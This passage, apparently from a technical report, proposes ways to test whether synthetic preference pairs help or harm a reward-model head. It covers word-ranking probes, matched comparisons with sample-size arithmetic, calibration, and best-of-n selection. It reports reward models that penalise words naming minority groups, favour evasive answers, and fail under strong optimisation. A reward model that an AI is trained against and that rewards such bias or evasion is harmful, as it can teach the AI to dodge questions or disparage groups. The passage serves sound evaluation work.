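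When Christian and colleagues asked for the best thing ever, two reward models from the same developer ranked the answers quite differently. One put "love" and "wonder" near the top, and the other put "freedom" first. The second model also ranked "homosexuals" next to last, between "jihadists" and a fragment of computer code. The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in the rejected responses of safety data, and that the reward models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves. Some evasive answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well both on this question and when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever. Most models also favoured common words, which suggests that tendencies of the base language model had carried over into the scores.

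This test is easy to adapt to LENS. Because the language model is frozen, a developer can compute the 128,000 embeddings once, then score them with both the augmented and the unaugmented head in seconds. Sorting the words by how much their rank changed would show which ones the synthetic pairs had trained the head to rank higher or lower. If the names of minority groups had dropped, or refusals had risen, someone reading the first few hundred entries would probably notice.

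However, one-word answers are very different from summaries of Reddit posts, and a strange score for a code fragment may never matter. The developer should repeat the search with several questions, then check any suspicious word in full responses. Christian and colleagues found similar biases in longer sequences with a search that changes tokens step by step to raise or lower the score.

### A comparison that isolates the synthetic pairs

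To find out what synthetic pairs do, a developer should train three heads on the same frozen embeddings, with equal effort spent on tuning each:

- one on 1,000 parent pairs
- one on the same parents and their synthetic pairs
- one on the same parents and another 1,000 pairs that people have labelled

The last head shows how many extra human labels would match the benefit of the synthetic pairs. Further heads could add the missing training controls, such as a direct penalty on steep scores.

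The developer should repeat everything about ten times, with a new draw of parents and a new random seed each time. If accuracy has a standard deviation of one point between runs, the difference between two heads has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which falls to about 0.45 when averaged over ten runs. A two-point improvement would then be easy to distinguish from noise.

The test needs new responses and new human judgements. Suppose the unaugmented head ranks 70% of fresh pairs correctly, and the developer wants to know whether augmentation raises this to 72%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, testing the heads on separate sets of pairs would take

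(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.02² ≈ 8,070

pairs for each head. Testing both on the same pairs is much more efficient, because only the pairs they rank differently affect the comparison. If they disagree on a share *D* of pairs, the number needed is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × *D* / 0.02²

or 1,960 pairs when *D* is 10% and 3,920 when it is 20%. The developer can measure *D* before paying for any labels.

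People also only need to judge the pairs on which the heads disagree. With *D* at 10%, that is 196 pairs out of 1,960. Human error raises both numbers. If each judgement is wrong 13% of the time, a true difference of two points shrinks to about 1.5, and the developer needs 3,580 pairs and 358 judgements. At an error rate of 25%, the developer needs 7,840 pairs and 784 judgements. Ten runs would produce more disagreements than one, but a single comparison would still take less work than labelling the 1,000 parents.

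After the overall test, a developer can look for harm on particular topics, settling for detecting only larger differences. Detecting a ten-point drop on one topic takes about 155 pairs if the heads disagree on 20% of them, ignoring human error. With twenty topics, at least one will probably look significant by chance, so any apparent harm needs a second test on new pairs.

The developer should also have five people judge each disputed pair, to separate clear preferences from close calls. An improvement on pairs where all five agree is good evidence that the head has learned something people care about. If the whole improvement came from pairs where the judges split three to two, it could reflect little more than the tastes of those particular judges.

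Checking calibration requires a random sample of pairs, including those on which the heads agree. When a head gives one response a 90% chance of winning, people should prefer that response about 90% of the time. If the augmented head is overconfident, the developer can divide all its scores by a constant chosen on separate validation pairs, which leaves every ranking unchanged. If both heads are adjusted this way and the augmented head still has a higher loss on human-labelled pairs, overconfidence wasn't its only problem.

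The harmful and harmless edits suggested for measuring embedding distances can also show whether training on noisy copies has taught the head to ignore details. A good head scores an accurate summary well above a version made false by changing one word, and its score barely changes after a harmless edit. If the augmented head's score changes less for both kinds of edit, the head has become smoother without learning which differences matter.

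The last test compares the heads under increasingly strong selection. For each of several hundred prompts, the language model writes 4,096 responses. The developer takes the response that each head scores highest among the first 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, and then among all of them. People compare the two heads' selections without knowing which is which. About 200 judged prompts at each step are enough to detect a 60% to 40% preference. If the augmented head wins at 16 and loses at 1,024, the synthetic pairs have improved its ordinary rankings but added errors that appear only when it selects from many responses. If it keeps its lead, the developer can go on to reinforcement learning and have people compare the two resulting language models at several points during training. These comparisons are needed because a reward model can fail during reinforcement learning even after passing every test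 on a fixed set of responses.
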